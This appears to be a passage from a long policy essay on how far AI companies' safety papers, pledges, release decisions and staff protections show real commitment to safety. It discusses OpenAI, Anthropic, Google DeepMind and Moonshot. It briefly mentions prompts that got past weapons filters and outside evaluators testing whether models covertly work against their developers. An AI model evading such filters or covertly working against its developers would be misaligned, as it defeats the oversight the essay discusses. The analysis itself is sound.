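An organisation chart can't show how much safety work a company does. Suppose 25 people work full-time on long-term safety, and the company moves them all to product teams, where each spends two days a week on it. The company can truthfully say that all 25 still work on safety, but the amount of work has fallen from 25 full-time posts to the equivalent of 10. The drop would be slow to show in publications, because papers on the old team's finished experiments might keep coming out for a year.

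An outsider would need to know:

- how many hours people spend on the subject before and after the change
- how much computing power they get
- whether the company replaces those who leave
- who can delay a release on safety grounds, and who can overrule that person

Companies rarely publish any of this, but departures are partly visible. Fortune (2024) named eight people besides Sutskever and Leike who had left OpenAI by that August, including the co-founder John Schulman. Meyer reports that around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left within months. Reassigning researchers doesn't keep their work going if they then resign, so unless OpenAI quickly hired people of similar ability, its capacity for this kind of research probably shrank in 2024.

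The evidence on Preparedness is more mixed. Apparently nobody lost a job, and the team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed to work on the risks of AI that improves itself. OpenAI has also named the executive in charge, but it hasn't published the hours, the computing power or the rule for stopping a release.

It would help to know how often OpenAI dissolves teams that don't work on safety. The Next Web cites a count of twelve executives who had left by August 2026, and notes that the company also closed its video app, Sora, as Altman told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. If OpenAI dissolves other teams at about the same rate, the end of a safety team is little evidence of its attitude to safety in particular. Still, a company that considered safety work essential would presumably protect it during a general reorganization.

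### Scoring promises to the White House

Single cases can mislead, so it is better to compare many companies on the same promises. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company hires outsiders to attack its models before release, or rewards people who report flaws.

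A company scored a point if its own published documents showed that it met the indicator by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest by discussing them with colleagues.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | 83% |
| Google | 80% |
| Meta, Amazon | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia | 50% |
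| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

Small differences near the top shouldn't carry much weight. Wang and colleagues call OpenAI the highest scorer but list Anthropic and Microsoft with the same figure. They also give an average of 74% for the top six companies, whereas the listed scores average 77%. (Their list omits Salesforce, the sixteenth company.)

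The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34% on encouraging outsiders to report flaws. The highest average was 92%, for marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because companies whose models don't produce either received the points automatically.

One commitment covered both advancing safety research and "empowering trust and safety teams", and Wang and colleagues scored the two separately. OpenAI got the point for research, but only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering teams, which required documents showing that a team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Inflection scored 37% overall, so a company can evidently do badly on most of the rubric and still document that its safety staff have resources or authority.

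The failed indicator fits the story of Superalignment but doesn't confirm it. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and news reports, so Kahn's findings couldn't have affected the score. They also gave a company credit for a helpful step even when its other actions worked against that step.

### Why the scores can't test the inference

Comparing these scores with counts of safety papers can't reliably show whether companies that publish more also keep more promises. The comparable counts cover only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and different counts rank the three in different orders. Their White House scores are also close, at 83%, 80% (for Google as a whole) and 83%. With only three companies, two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in six.

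Adding the other companies would create a different problem, because wealth could make papers and scores rise together even if neither had anything to do with commitment. The six highest scorers are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading AI companies, and most of them are rich. A rich company can afford both researchers who write papers and policy staff who write the documents that earn points.

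The most serious difficulty is that the scores depend on what companies disclose. Suppose two companies each keep 24 of the 30 promises. An open company documents 20 of those 24 and scores 67%, while a secretive one documents 10 and scores 33%. The open company probably publishes more safety papers too, so the company with more papers would appear to keep more promises, even though both kept the same number.

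Eight of the indicators also directly reward public reporting or safety research, so part of any correlation would come from counting the same openness twice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited because the companies mostly never promised to publish proof, and they recommend that future commitments allow public verification.

### When research changed what a company did

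Safety research has also affected some products and releases. The most obvious example is training on human feedback, but adopting it is weak evidence of commitment to safety because it also improves the product.

A better case is Anthropic's work on filters that stop a model from helping people make weapons. In early 2025, its researchers described a method in which separate models, trained on artificial examples, check both what a user asks and what the main model answers. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with filters of this kind, saying it couldn't rule out that the model would give dangerous help with such weapons. An admirer of Anthropic's papers would have predicted that the company would put the research to use in this way.

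The filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions, but they also allowed Anthropic to release the model. Research that reduces a safeguard's drawbacks is valuable and may prevent harm, but it means that the company doesn't have to choose between safety and revenue. This case is therefore good evidence that Anthropic puts its research to use, and weaker evidence of what it would do if no such safeguard existed. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause unilaterally.

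OpenAI provides the clearest example of safety testing that slowed a model down. The Next Web reports that in early August 2026 the company slowed its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what OpenAI called a critical threshold. OpenAI's published framework for catastrophic risks is meant for this kind of decision.

Anyone who had predicted OpenAI's conduct from the end of its safety teams would probably have expected it to press on rather than delay, so the pessimistic inference can fail too. The reports don't say who made the decision or whether any published research influenced it. It might have come from former members of the Preparedness team, security staff worried about another break-in, or executives who didn't want a break-in shortly before a stock market listing. With regulators and members of Congress already asking questions about the Hugging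 Face incident, even a company uncommitted to safety might have thought a delay was in its interest.

The known cases are a poor guide to how often companies listen to their safety researchers. Most of the researchers' successes inside a company are not public. But companies like to announce when they listened, and have little reason to announce when they didn't.

### What a proper test would need

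A proper test would measure conduct without relying on what companies choose to disclose. Outside evaluators could record how much access and time a company promised them and how much they received. Victims of an incident, such as Hugging Face, can describe what happened to them, and court cases can reveal internal documents. Each source has gaps, but they are less likely to be the same as the gaps in a company's publication record.

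The conduct would also have to come after the research. A company may start publishing on a subject in response to an accident, or because it has already decided to add a safeguard, and in those cases the papers don't predict anything. Researchers could count the papers up to some date, write down what they expect each company to do, and then look only at later decisions. Ideally, the people judging those decisions wouldn't know which company had published what.

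The small number of companies also makes any link between papers and conduct hard to detect. If the correlation were 0.5, which is fairly strong, a study would need about 29 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI Safety Index grades nine, and with that few, even a correlation of 0.6 would not reach that standard.

Studying individual decisions would partly solve the problem of having so few companies, because each company makes many decisions. Researchers could look at every major release over several years and check whether each company delayed or restricted models more often after publishing more safety research. Comparing each company with itself would reduce the effect of lasting differences in wealth or openness. Fifty releases from five companies would still provide much less evidence than fifty independent cases, because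 the same few executives make most of the decisions. A new chief executive or a new law could also change both what a company publishes and how it acts.

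## What has a company given up for safety?

Most papers, posts and petitions require a company to give up little. Companies seem to have given up more in a few cases since 2022, when they held models back, refused a powerful customer or removed useful material from training data. How much such an act reveals about a company's commitment to safety depends partly on when the losses come and whether the company can stop them.

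### Four ways to pay

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) describes four kinds of costly signal. The political scientist Kai Quek derived them in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) from two questions: whether the sender takes the loss now or later, and whether the size of the loss depends on what the sender does afterwards.

| Kind | When the sender pays | Does keeping the promise change the cost? | AI example |
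|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a sender who breaks the promise pays | Publicly committing to test models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Letting others verify AI systems year after year |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, keeping it recovers some of the cost | Investing in models that people can interpret more easily |

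One act can combine several kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. Quek adds that a sender can sometimes stop paying installments, and then needs some further penalty to make the promise believable. OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team had this weakness, because the company could stop providing it.

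Quek also found in experiments that sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made a sender more believable only when the costs were high. Reducible costs helped even when they were low.

### Claude's late release

CSET's example of a company giving up revenue for safety was Anthropic, which had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 but held it back until a competitor had released something similar. According to a passage in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, Anthropic was showing that it would avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to set off. In its paper, CSET treated the lost revenue as an installment cost. CSET was less impressed by the system card, a report on a model's risks and safeguards, that OpenAI had published with GPT-4.

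This sacrifice is easy to overstate in hindsight. How much it shows about Anthropic's commitment to safety depends on what the company expected to lose, and in 2022 hardly anyone expected a chatbot to attract so many users so quickly. Anthropic may have given up a much larger lead than it thought.

Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, sat on OpenAI's board. Futurism, citing the *New York Times*, says that Sam Altman reprimanded Toner and wrote to colleagues that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. Altman then tried to have Toner removed. The Decoder, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that directors compared notes and found that he had falsely claimed some of them supported the removal. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but not manipulative. In *Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT*, Toner says that Altman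 lied to other directors, though she also thinks the press made far too much of the paper. The board dismissed Altman that November, and he was back within five days.

The paper may have been only a pretext for trying to remove Toner. Willison (2023) quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who argued that removing her would have given Altman a temporary majority, and so the power to choose further directors. If Altman's stated worry was sincere, though, he thought a few pages on which company looked safer could do OpenAI real harm. A company that values its reputation this highly will also give up a lot to improve it, whether or not it is committed to safety.

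### Four tests

Four questions help in judging any apparent sacrifice:

- **Who pays?** The company may pass the cost to customers or competitors.
- **Would an uncommitted company pay too?** If so, the act doesn't separate the two kinds.
- **Can outsiders verify it?** They need to check both the act and what the company would otherwise have done.
- **Can the company undo it?** A sacrifice that ends when it becomes inconvenient reveals less about the next one.

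When Anthropic delayed Claude, the company and its investors lost months that they could not get back. Outsiders can check the release date but not whether the chatbot was ready earlier, and a company not committed to safety might have waited just to finish its product. Anthropic could also drop the policy behind the delay. A forum post summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models, before it began releasing models that it described as frontier. Whether anyone promised this is disputed.

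### A model for selected partners

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't intend to release to the public. *The Deferral Trap* explains that the model was so good at hacking that Anthropic considered a broad release irresponsible. Instead the company gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing, so that defenders could get ahead of attackers.

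By limiting the release to its partners, Anthropic gave up whatever it could have earned from other customers, and security firms outside the programme went without a useful tool. But *The Compute Confession* (Pouladian, 2026) argues that the real constraint was hardware, and that Anthropic didn't have enough to run the model for the public. If so, a company with no commitment to safety would have limited the release in the same way and called it caution. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, which a company short of hardware might also have picked as customers. They also included the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports free software, which fits the safety explanation somewhat better. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how much spare computing capacity Anthropic had that April.

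A sceptic can also argue that calling a model too powerful to sell is very effective advertising. TheWhiteBox's *Playing Dirty, the Mythos Lie, Prices* notes that OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5, which has similar hacking abilities, and that no catastrophe had occurred several days later. It also recalls that OpenAI once considered GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, too dangerous to release. Several days is a short trial, though, and a head start for defenders could be valuable even if a full release would not have caused a catastrophe. Still, a company can easily lift the limits on a release, and competitors can make those limits pointless by releasing similar models.

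OpenAI's decision to slow down a model in August 2026 is harder to assess. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, so they can't tell whether the company gave up three months or a week.

### Moonshot's missing data

The Chinese company Moonshot has disclosed how much capability it gave up for safety. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The released model was still much better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33%. Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth.

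Moonshot loses business if security professionals choose another model, but most customers want help with ordinary work and will never notice. The company also gets favourable headlines and perhaps some trust from foreign businesses that are nervous about Chinese models. A company that wasn't committed to safety might well make the same trade.

Moonshot made the model's weights public in November, so anybody can check the 81%, but checking the 90.5% requires a version trained on the full data, which nobody outside the company has. The company's sacrifice was small but unusually measurable. It is less dependable as a protection for everybody else, because Moonshot could restore the material in its next model and other people could use the public weights to train the missing skills back into this one.

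### Asking for a law

Supporting a strict law could be a very strong signal of commitment to safety, because a company can't withdraw a law when it becomes inconvenient. But a law also binds competitors. Rosenstock notes that even well-intentioned companies may be unable to afford better practices on their own. A law removes this difficulty by requiring the same practices of everyone, and may leave the company that asked for it better off.

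A company gives up least when the law requires what it already does. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in 2023, and eleven other companies followed. Williams and Freund say in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Companies that already had such a framework could support these laws without giving up much, while competitors without one had more work to do. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's current framework, thinks regulation usually works this way. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he observes that policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry, so it is much easier to require what companies already do.

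Opinions of Anthropic's record differ. The forum post about "second-best" models accuses the company of lobbying against strong regulation. Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, say more mildly that if no company can safely slow down alone, as Anthropic argues, then Anthropic should be pushing harder for rules that slow everyone.

A company's support for regulation would be most convincing if the company backed a rule that its own next model might fail, and did so early enough to affect whether the rule passed. None of the laws that grew out of the companies' frameworks comes close to being such a rule.

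### Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for foreign adversaries. According to *The Cage Without a Lock* (2026), he barred military contractors from doing business with the company and ordered federal agencies to stop using its models within six months. Savine explains in *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects* that Anthropic had refused to help build mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

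The Pentagon's own business was fairly small. *Demonstrating Restraint* mentions military awards to Anthropic and three competitors with a ceiling of $200 million, which is about 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. The ban on contractors threatened much more of Anthropic's business, because many large companies sell something to the military.

This sacrifice is easier to verify than most because the government announced the punishment itself, and Hegseth, who accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", had no reason to make the company look principled. Other companies' choices help show what an uncommitted company might have done. Savine reports that OpenAI took the Pentagon's contract, and Google later signed one without any veto over military uses.

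A sceptic would answer that Anthropic had more to gain from refusing. Many of its researchers and customers had chosen it for its principles, and some staff might have quit if it had given in. It may also have expected to lose less than the designation threatened. It planned to sue, and Drew (2026) argued in *Anthropic Has a Strong Legal Case Against Trump’s DoD* that its chances were good. But a lawsuit is slow and uncertain, and customers can leave before it is decided.

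The refusal was also narrow. It covered only some military uses, and Anthropic could later change which ones. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic among the companies that had once banned military applications and then gradually reversed that position. Press reports citing unnamed officials said the US military used Claude to help identify targets in Iran four days after the designation.

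Even so, this is probably the best evidence so far that Anthropic will give up revenue for a principle. It is much weaker evidence that the company would slow down, since refusing the Pentagon didn't require it to delay a model. Three days before the designation, Anthropic had withdrawn its best-known promise to delay models.

### The withdrawn pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is its framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause alone if it had to.

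Anthropic's policy always allowed exceptions. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund point out that these exceptions made every commitment conditional in principle.

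Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of its recommendations for the industry, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Existing safeguards stayed in place, but protection against thieves working for the most capable governments became a recommendation to the industry.

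Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. Anthropic itself decides whether either situation has arisen.

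Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive's remark to *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

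Karnofsky adds the less obvious reason that a pledge meant to make Anthropic act on danger was also discouraging it from admitting danger. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Meeting the requirements attached to them might have meant pausing for years, which gave everyone a motive to decide that the models hadn't reached the thresholds. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" toward that conclusion.

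The explanations for the revision don't entirely agree about timing. Anthropic, as quoted by Firstpost, said the policy environment "has shifted" towards competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were not very recent news, and that the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws. He had been pushing for it for about a year.

Whether the withdrawal counts against Anthropic depends largely on whether a pause by one company would make anyone safer. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible warning and might have led others to act. Karnofsky doubts it, because there may be a long period in which a company can show neither that its model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic had spent nine months in that position over weapons risks, despite running a well-resourced randomised trial. Karnofsky fears that a company pausing then would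 seem to be raising a false alarm, and says that some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity.

That argument is reasonable, but it is also very convenient for a company that doesn't want to pause. Karnofsky goes further and doesn't expect any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. He wrote in a personal capacity, but outsiders will rarely get a more direct statement about how much speed these companies would give up on their own.

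### Was the pledge ever a signal?

The pledge was a case of tying hands, so its value as a signal depended on what Anthropic expected to lose by breaking it. In a simple example with invented numbers, a company gains 10 if outsiders believe its pledge. There is an even chance that the pledge will one day require a pause, and the company would lose 200 by pausing. An uncommitted company intends to break the pledge if that happens, so it will make the pledge as long as half of what it would lose by breaking it is less than 10.

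| Cost of breaking the pledge | Would an uncommitted company make it? | Once a pause is due, is breaking it cheaper than pausing? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | No | Yes |
| 300 | No | No |

In the top row, the pledge reveals nothing about the company's commitment. In the middle row, it is a good signal when the company makes it, because an uncommitted company wouldn't, but it isn't strong enough to bind a company that later changes its mind. Enforcing a pause takes a much larger penalty than making the original promise informative.

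*Demonstrating Restraint* describes two ways such pledges weaken, and both apply to companies as well as states. First, power shifts, so a penalty that looks substantial today may look trivial compared with what whoever made the pledge could later gain by breaking it. Anthropic has grown enormously since 2023, so a pause would have become more expensive. Second, intentions change, as new people take over or the same people come to want different things.

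The size of the penalty for breaking a promise also depends on whether the people who could impose it benefit from the breach. *Demonstrating Restraint* doubts that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States benefited. Investors similarly stand to gain when an AI company drops a promise to stop selling its newest product, and some will have been relieved.

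Anthropic did lose trust elsewhere. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the withdrawal of commitments a "gut punch" and concluded that only "statements of intent" remained. But he also thought that breaking the commitments officially was more honest than breaking them silently later or rewriting them just before a release. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but came to a similar view, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

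None of this seems to have hurt the company commercially. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by late November Anthropic was a $1 trillion public company and was losing some of the allies who had helped build it. Nobody knows what it would have been worth had it kept the pledge, but it could evidently absorb any loss from not keeping it.

The strength of the original signal, though, depends on the penalty Anthropic expected in 2023 for changing the pledge. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies before joining the company, always regarded the first one as a draft to revise, and says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious design had he known how hard revision would be. If Anthropic's leaders thought the same, they expected little penalty, and the pledge belongs in the top row. The employees who invited outsiders to hold the company to it seem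 to have expected a penalty closer to the middle row's. On balance the pledge was probably a weak signal, and any careful reader could have seen the escape clause.

The policy did affect the company's behaviour. Karnofsky believes that without something like it, Anthropic's models would be less resistant to attempts to extract help with weapons. A public goal gave busy people in many departments a reason to cooperate, because missing it would have been embarrassing. That pressure got filters built, but it was not enough to make the company accept a pause of several years.

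### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, joined prominent critics in publishing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", uses "safety branding" to attract investors and employees, and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

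The statement singles out Anthropic because, in the organisers' words, it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". That is a fair reason to hold it to its promises, but it doesn't imply that competitors are safer, since companies that promised less had less to take back. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) had described a retreat across the industry in July.

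In February, Anthropic published the new policy with an official explanation, and Karnofsky defended it at length the same day, so "quietly" describes that change poorly. The word fits some earlier changes better. In May 2025, Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections. That same month, it revised their security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees skilled enough to steal a model. The company recorded the change in its public changelog and argued that the risks didn't warrant such protection. But the timing invites suspicion, because Anthropic narrowed the requirement just as it came due.

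The signatories include the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, who has warned about superintelligent AI for years. They also include Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster. It is striking that people who agree on so little else signed the same statement, but they may have done so for opposite reasons, some because they think Anthropic is reckless and others because it wants rules. Most of them gave up almost nothing by signing, and a few run technology companies. The statement is useful mainly for the facts it points to, which readers can check against Anthropic's policy.

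The criticism may have more effect on future promises. A pledge constrains a company only if somebody imposes consequences for breaking it, and the critics spoke up when Anthropic was unusually sensitive about its reputation. They were nine months too late to affect this decision, but the next company that considers dropping a pledge may expect more damage to its reputation. The drawback is that companies may respond by promising less.

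### Paying for the wrong thing

A company can give up a lot for something that doesn't reduce risk. This matters a great deal to people who want AI to be safe, but it hardly affects the sacrifice's value as a signal, since even burning money can distinguish two kinds of company if only one kind finds it worthwhile.

Karnofsky says Anthropic's old policy led the company to concentrate on stopping thieves from copying its models, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have made the company more secure in general. He also isn't sure the weapons filters were worth all the effort. An outsider who saw only how much work Anthropic did would have given it full credit for both.

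He would rather get as much risk reduction as possible "per unit of business pain". This is a sensible way to run a safety programme, but it gives outsiders only weak evidence of commitment. A company that follows it first adopts the effective safeguards that disrupt its business least, and an uncommitted company would often adopt those too, to please customers or avoid an accident. If outsiders reward only painful measures, they encourage companies to choose safeguards for how much they sacrifice rather than how well they work.

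An ineffective sacrifice can still be evidence of commitment if the company believed it would work. But good intentions with poor judgement may be as dangerous as indifference, so anyone deciding whether to *rely* on a company has to ask how much the sacrifice reduced risk as well as how much the company gave up. A unilateral pause would be among the strongest signals of commitment a company could send, but if Anthropic is right about its competitors, it might do little good.

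Reducible costs partly solve this problem, because the sender recovers some of the expense by doing what it promised. For instance, a company might spend heavily on tools for detecting deception in its models and recover the money only by using them to deploy models where customers need proof of safety. A company that planned to ignore the results would recover less. Such an investment wastes little if the company is committed, but the better the tools are for business, the more readily an uncommitted company will pay for them too.

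## What would make researchers' own words more credible?

A company usually has several ways to influence whether its safety researchers praise it or never mention it, such as contracts, a press office or shares that the researchers can't yet sell. If it gave up some of this influence in writing, researchers could criticise it more easily, so both their praise and their silence would be better evidence of its commitment to safety.

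Giving up this influence over what researchers say can be evidence of a company's commitment to safety, because a company that plans to do things its researchers will hate has more to lose by letting them complain. But the difference in what companies stand to lose may be too small to matter if researchers are still too afraid to speak.

### What companies have good reason to hide

Companies do need to keep some things secret:

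- **Security.** An account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief.
- **Misuse.** A paper on weapons filters might include the questions that got past them.
- **Trade secrets.** Rivals could copy a training method.
- **Personal data.** A study of people who confide in a chatbot may contain their conversations.

These four reasons usually justify removing a passage, and only occasionally a whole conclusion. A researcher can report that a filter failed without printing the question that got past it. None of them justifies withholding a finding that is merely embarrassing, so a good arrangement requires the company to state its reason.

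### Waiving non-disparagement

The simplest step is for a company to write to all current and former employees and permanently release them from any promise not to criticise it. They would still be bound by their duty of confidentiality and by defamation law, so the company would give up only its protection against honest criticism.

In 2024, OpenAI released most of its former staff from non-disparagement terms, and Anthropic promised, in the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, not to use such terms in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Google told former UK staff of DeepMind that it wouldn't enforce their lifelong clause. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), the company is also considering amending existing contracts retroactively. Sofia Liguori, whose resignation exposed the clause, told Steinhorn that she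 had found no other frontier company with one so restrictive. If she is right, the amendment would only let Google catch up with its competitors.

A company can evade its own waiver fairly easily. If the waiver covers only "safety concerns", somebody has to decide whether an objection to a military contract counts. A confidentiality clause that covers everything an employee learns at work would still forbid most of the criticism the waiver allows. Managers can also still favor employees who criticize the company less when deciding promotions.

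Even an imperfect waiver could make silence much more informative. In the earlier invented example, serious criticism was three times as common at the uncommitted company. If only a tenth of that criticism becomes public, the silence of ten researchers who decide independently favours commitment by about 1.5 to 1. If a waiver raised the share to half, the ratio would be about 12 to 1. A waiver probably wouldn't raise it that far by itself, since the "miasma of fear" Richard Ngo described at OpenAI didn't depend on a contract clause.

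### A right to publish, with a deadline

A company could also give its researchers a written right to publish safety findings. A researcher would submit a paper, and the company would have, say, 30 days to object. It would have to identify the passage it objected to and state which of the four reasons applied. If it missed the deadline, the researcher could publish. Someone outside the communications department, and preferably outside the company, would settle disputes.

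Universities have long dealt with a similar situation when companies pay for their research. The contract commonly gives the company a month or two to check a paper for confidential material and file patents, but no veto over the conclusions.

An AI company would give up more by doing this than by granting a waiver, because it could no longer hold back an awkward result until after a launch. Google DeepMind's reported six-month delay for "strategic" papers might still be allowed for a paper that contained a real trade secret, but the company could not delay a paper because it made Gemini look worse than its rivals.

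A company determined to suppress embarrassing results would call them trade secrets or ask for one revision after another. It could also act earlier by refusing computing power for a follow-up experiment that might confirm a worrying result. A contract could prevent endless revisions by setting a deadline that doesn't restart with each request. It seems harder for a contract to prevent the company from refusing an experiment, because deciding which experiments to fund is an ordinary part of managing research.

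No frontier AI company appears to have given its employees such a right. OpenAI has come closer with an outside group, Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers and has agreed to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of the terms, under which OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

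### Counting what the company blocked

A company that won't give up its veto could at least report twice a year how many safety papers its researchers submitted, how many it approved, delayed or refused, and why.

In the earlier example, a company published all 10 of its reassuring studies but only 2 of its 10 worrying ones. A reader who knows that the company refused to publish 8 papers can work out that between 2 and 10 of the 20 studies were worrying, or 10% to 50%. That range is wide, but it includes the true figure of 50% and shows the reader that the published papers alone are not a reliable guide.

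Reporting the number of blocked papers takes little staff time and reveals almost nothing a thief or a competitor could use. If the exact number were sensitive, the company could give a range, as American technology companies do when they report secret government demands for customer data. The main drawback is embarrassment, mainly for companies that block many papers, so reporting might distinguish them from companies that block few better than many measures that take more effort.

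A company can most easily keep the number down by making sure researchers never submit the papers. A manager can persuade an author to withdraw one, or researchers can learn which subjects to avoid. Counting projects when they begin would help. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish clinical trials unless they were registered before the first patient enrolled, partly so that sponsors can't quietly drop disappointing trials. An AI company's list of projects would reveal more about its plans than a count of papers, so an outsider could keep the list confidential and release it after a year or two.

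No frontier AI company appears to publish either figure.

### Pay that criticism can't endanger

A researcher's contract could state that vested shares belong to them whatever they say about the company. The company might keep a right to recover shares from someone a court found had stolen its secrets. In the 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for this protection and for an end to bans on risk-related criticism. That year OpenAI gave former staff part of this protection by telling them it would not cancel their vested units.

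A private company decides when its shareholders may sell and who may take part, so it could let a critic keep their shares but exclude them from the next sale. The contract would therefore also need to promise former employees the same chances to sell as everyone else. This matters less at Anthropic now that the company is publicly listed, because former employees will be able to sell on the open market once any initial restrictions end.

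Unvested shares are a harder problem. Jacob Coxon lost his because he left Anthropic before six months were up, and a rule about vested pay would not have helped him. Companies could let shares vest monthly from the start, so that researchers would lose less money by leaving in protest. But they would also lose less by leaving for a competitor, which is what most companies delay vesting to prevent, so even a company committed to safety might reasonably refuse.

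### The union vote in London

All these promises help only if a company keeps them, and a single researcher can do little to make it do so. Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to gain some power collectively.

On 12 November 2026 the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body that resolves disputes between employers and unions. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot that Google would legally have to respect. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing *WIRED*, reports that about 1,000 staff in "product-focused roles" would qualify. Steinhorn gives 1,200 and wrote on 1 December that they would be voting soon. Neither figure shows how many of these staff are safety researchers.

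A union can give outsiders a better account of a company because its officials don't work there. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union said under his own name that management had treated earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while the two DeepMind employees who spoke to Steinhorn stayed anonymous. Google's spokesperson said it had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and had acted in good faith from the outset.

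The organisers also want a right to refuse work for ethical reasons, especially on technology that would let armed forces automate killing. Google would lose some control over who works on what, and it might face a strike. According to Steinhorn, Google's legal position is that staff may negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over contracts and technologies. British law gives this position considerable support. A union that wins recognition by this route can normally insist on bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, but it needs the employer's agreement to bargain over anything else. So the staff could win the vote and still have no contractual right to refuse a project or to criticise one.

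Bargaining over projects need not expose secrets. Union representatives could see details of a disputed project under a confidentiality agreement and still be free to disclose that there was a dispute and what kind of work it involved.

A vote for the union would be good evidence of what the staff think, but weak evidence of Google's commitment to safety, because the law requires Google to respect the result. Recognising the union voluntarily would have been more informative. The union would not be a neutral source either, because it has members to recruit and pay to negotiate, and this campaign grew mostly out of objections to military contracts. So if it never mentioned loss of control over AI, that would not mean its members were satisfied with how Google handles the danger.

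### Outsiders at OpenAI

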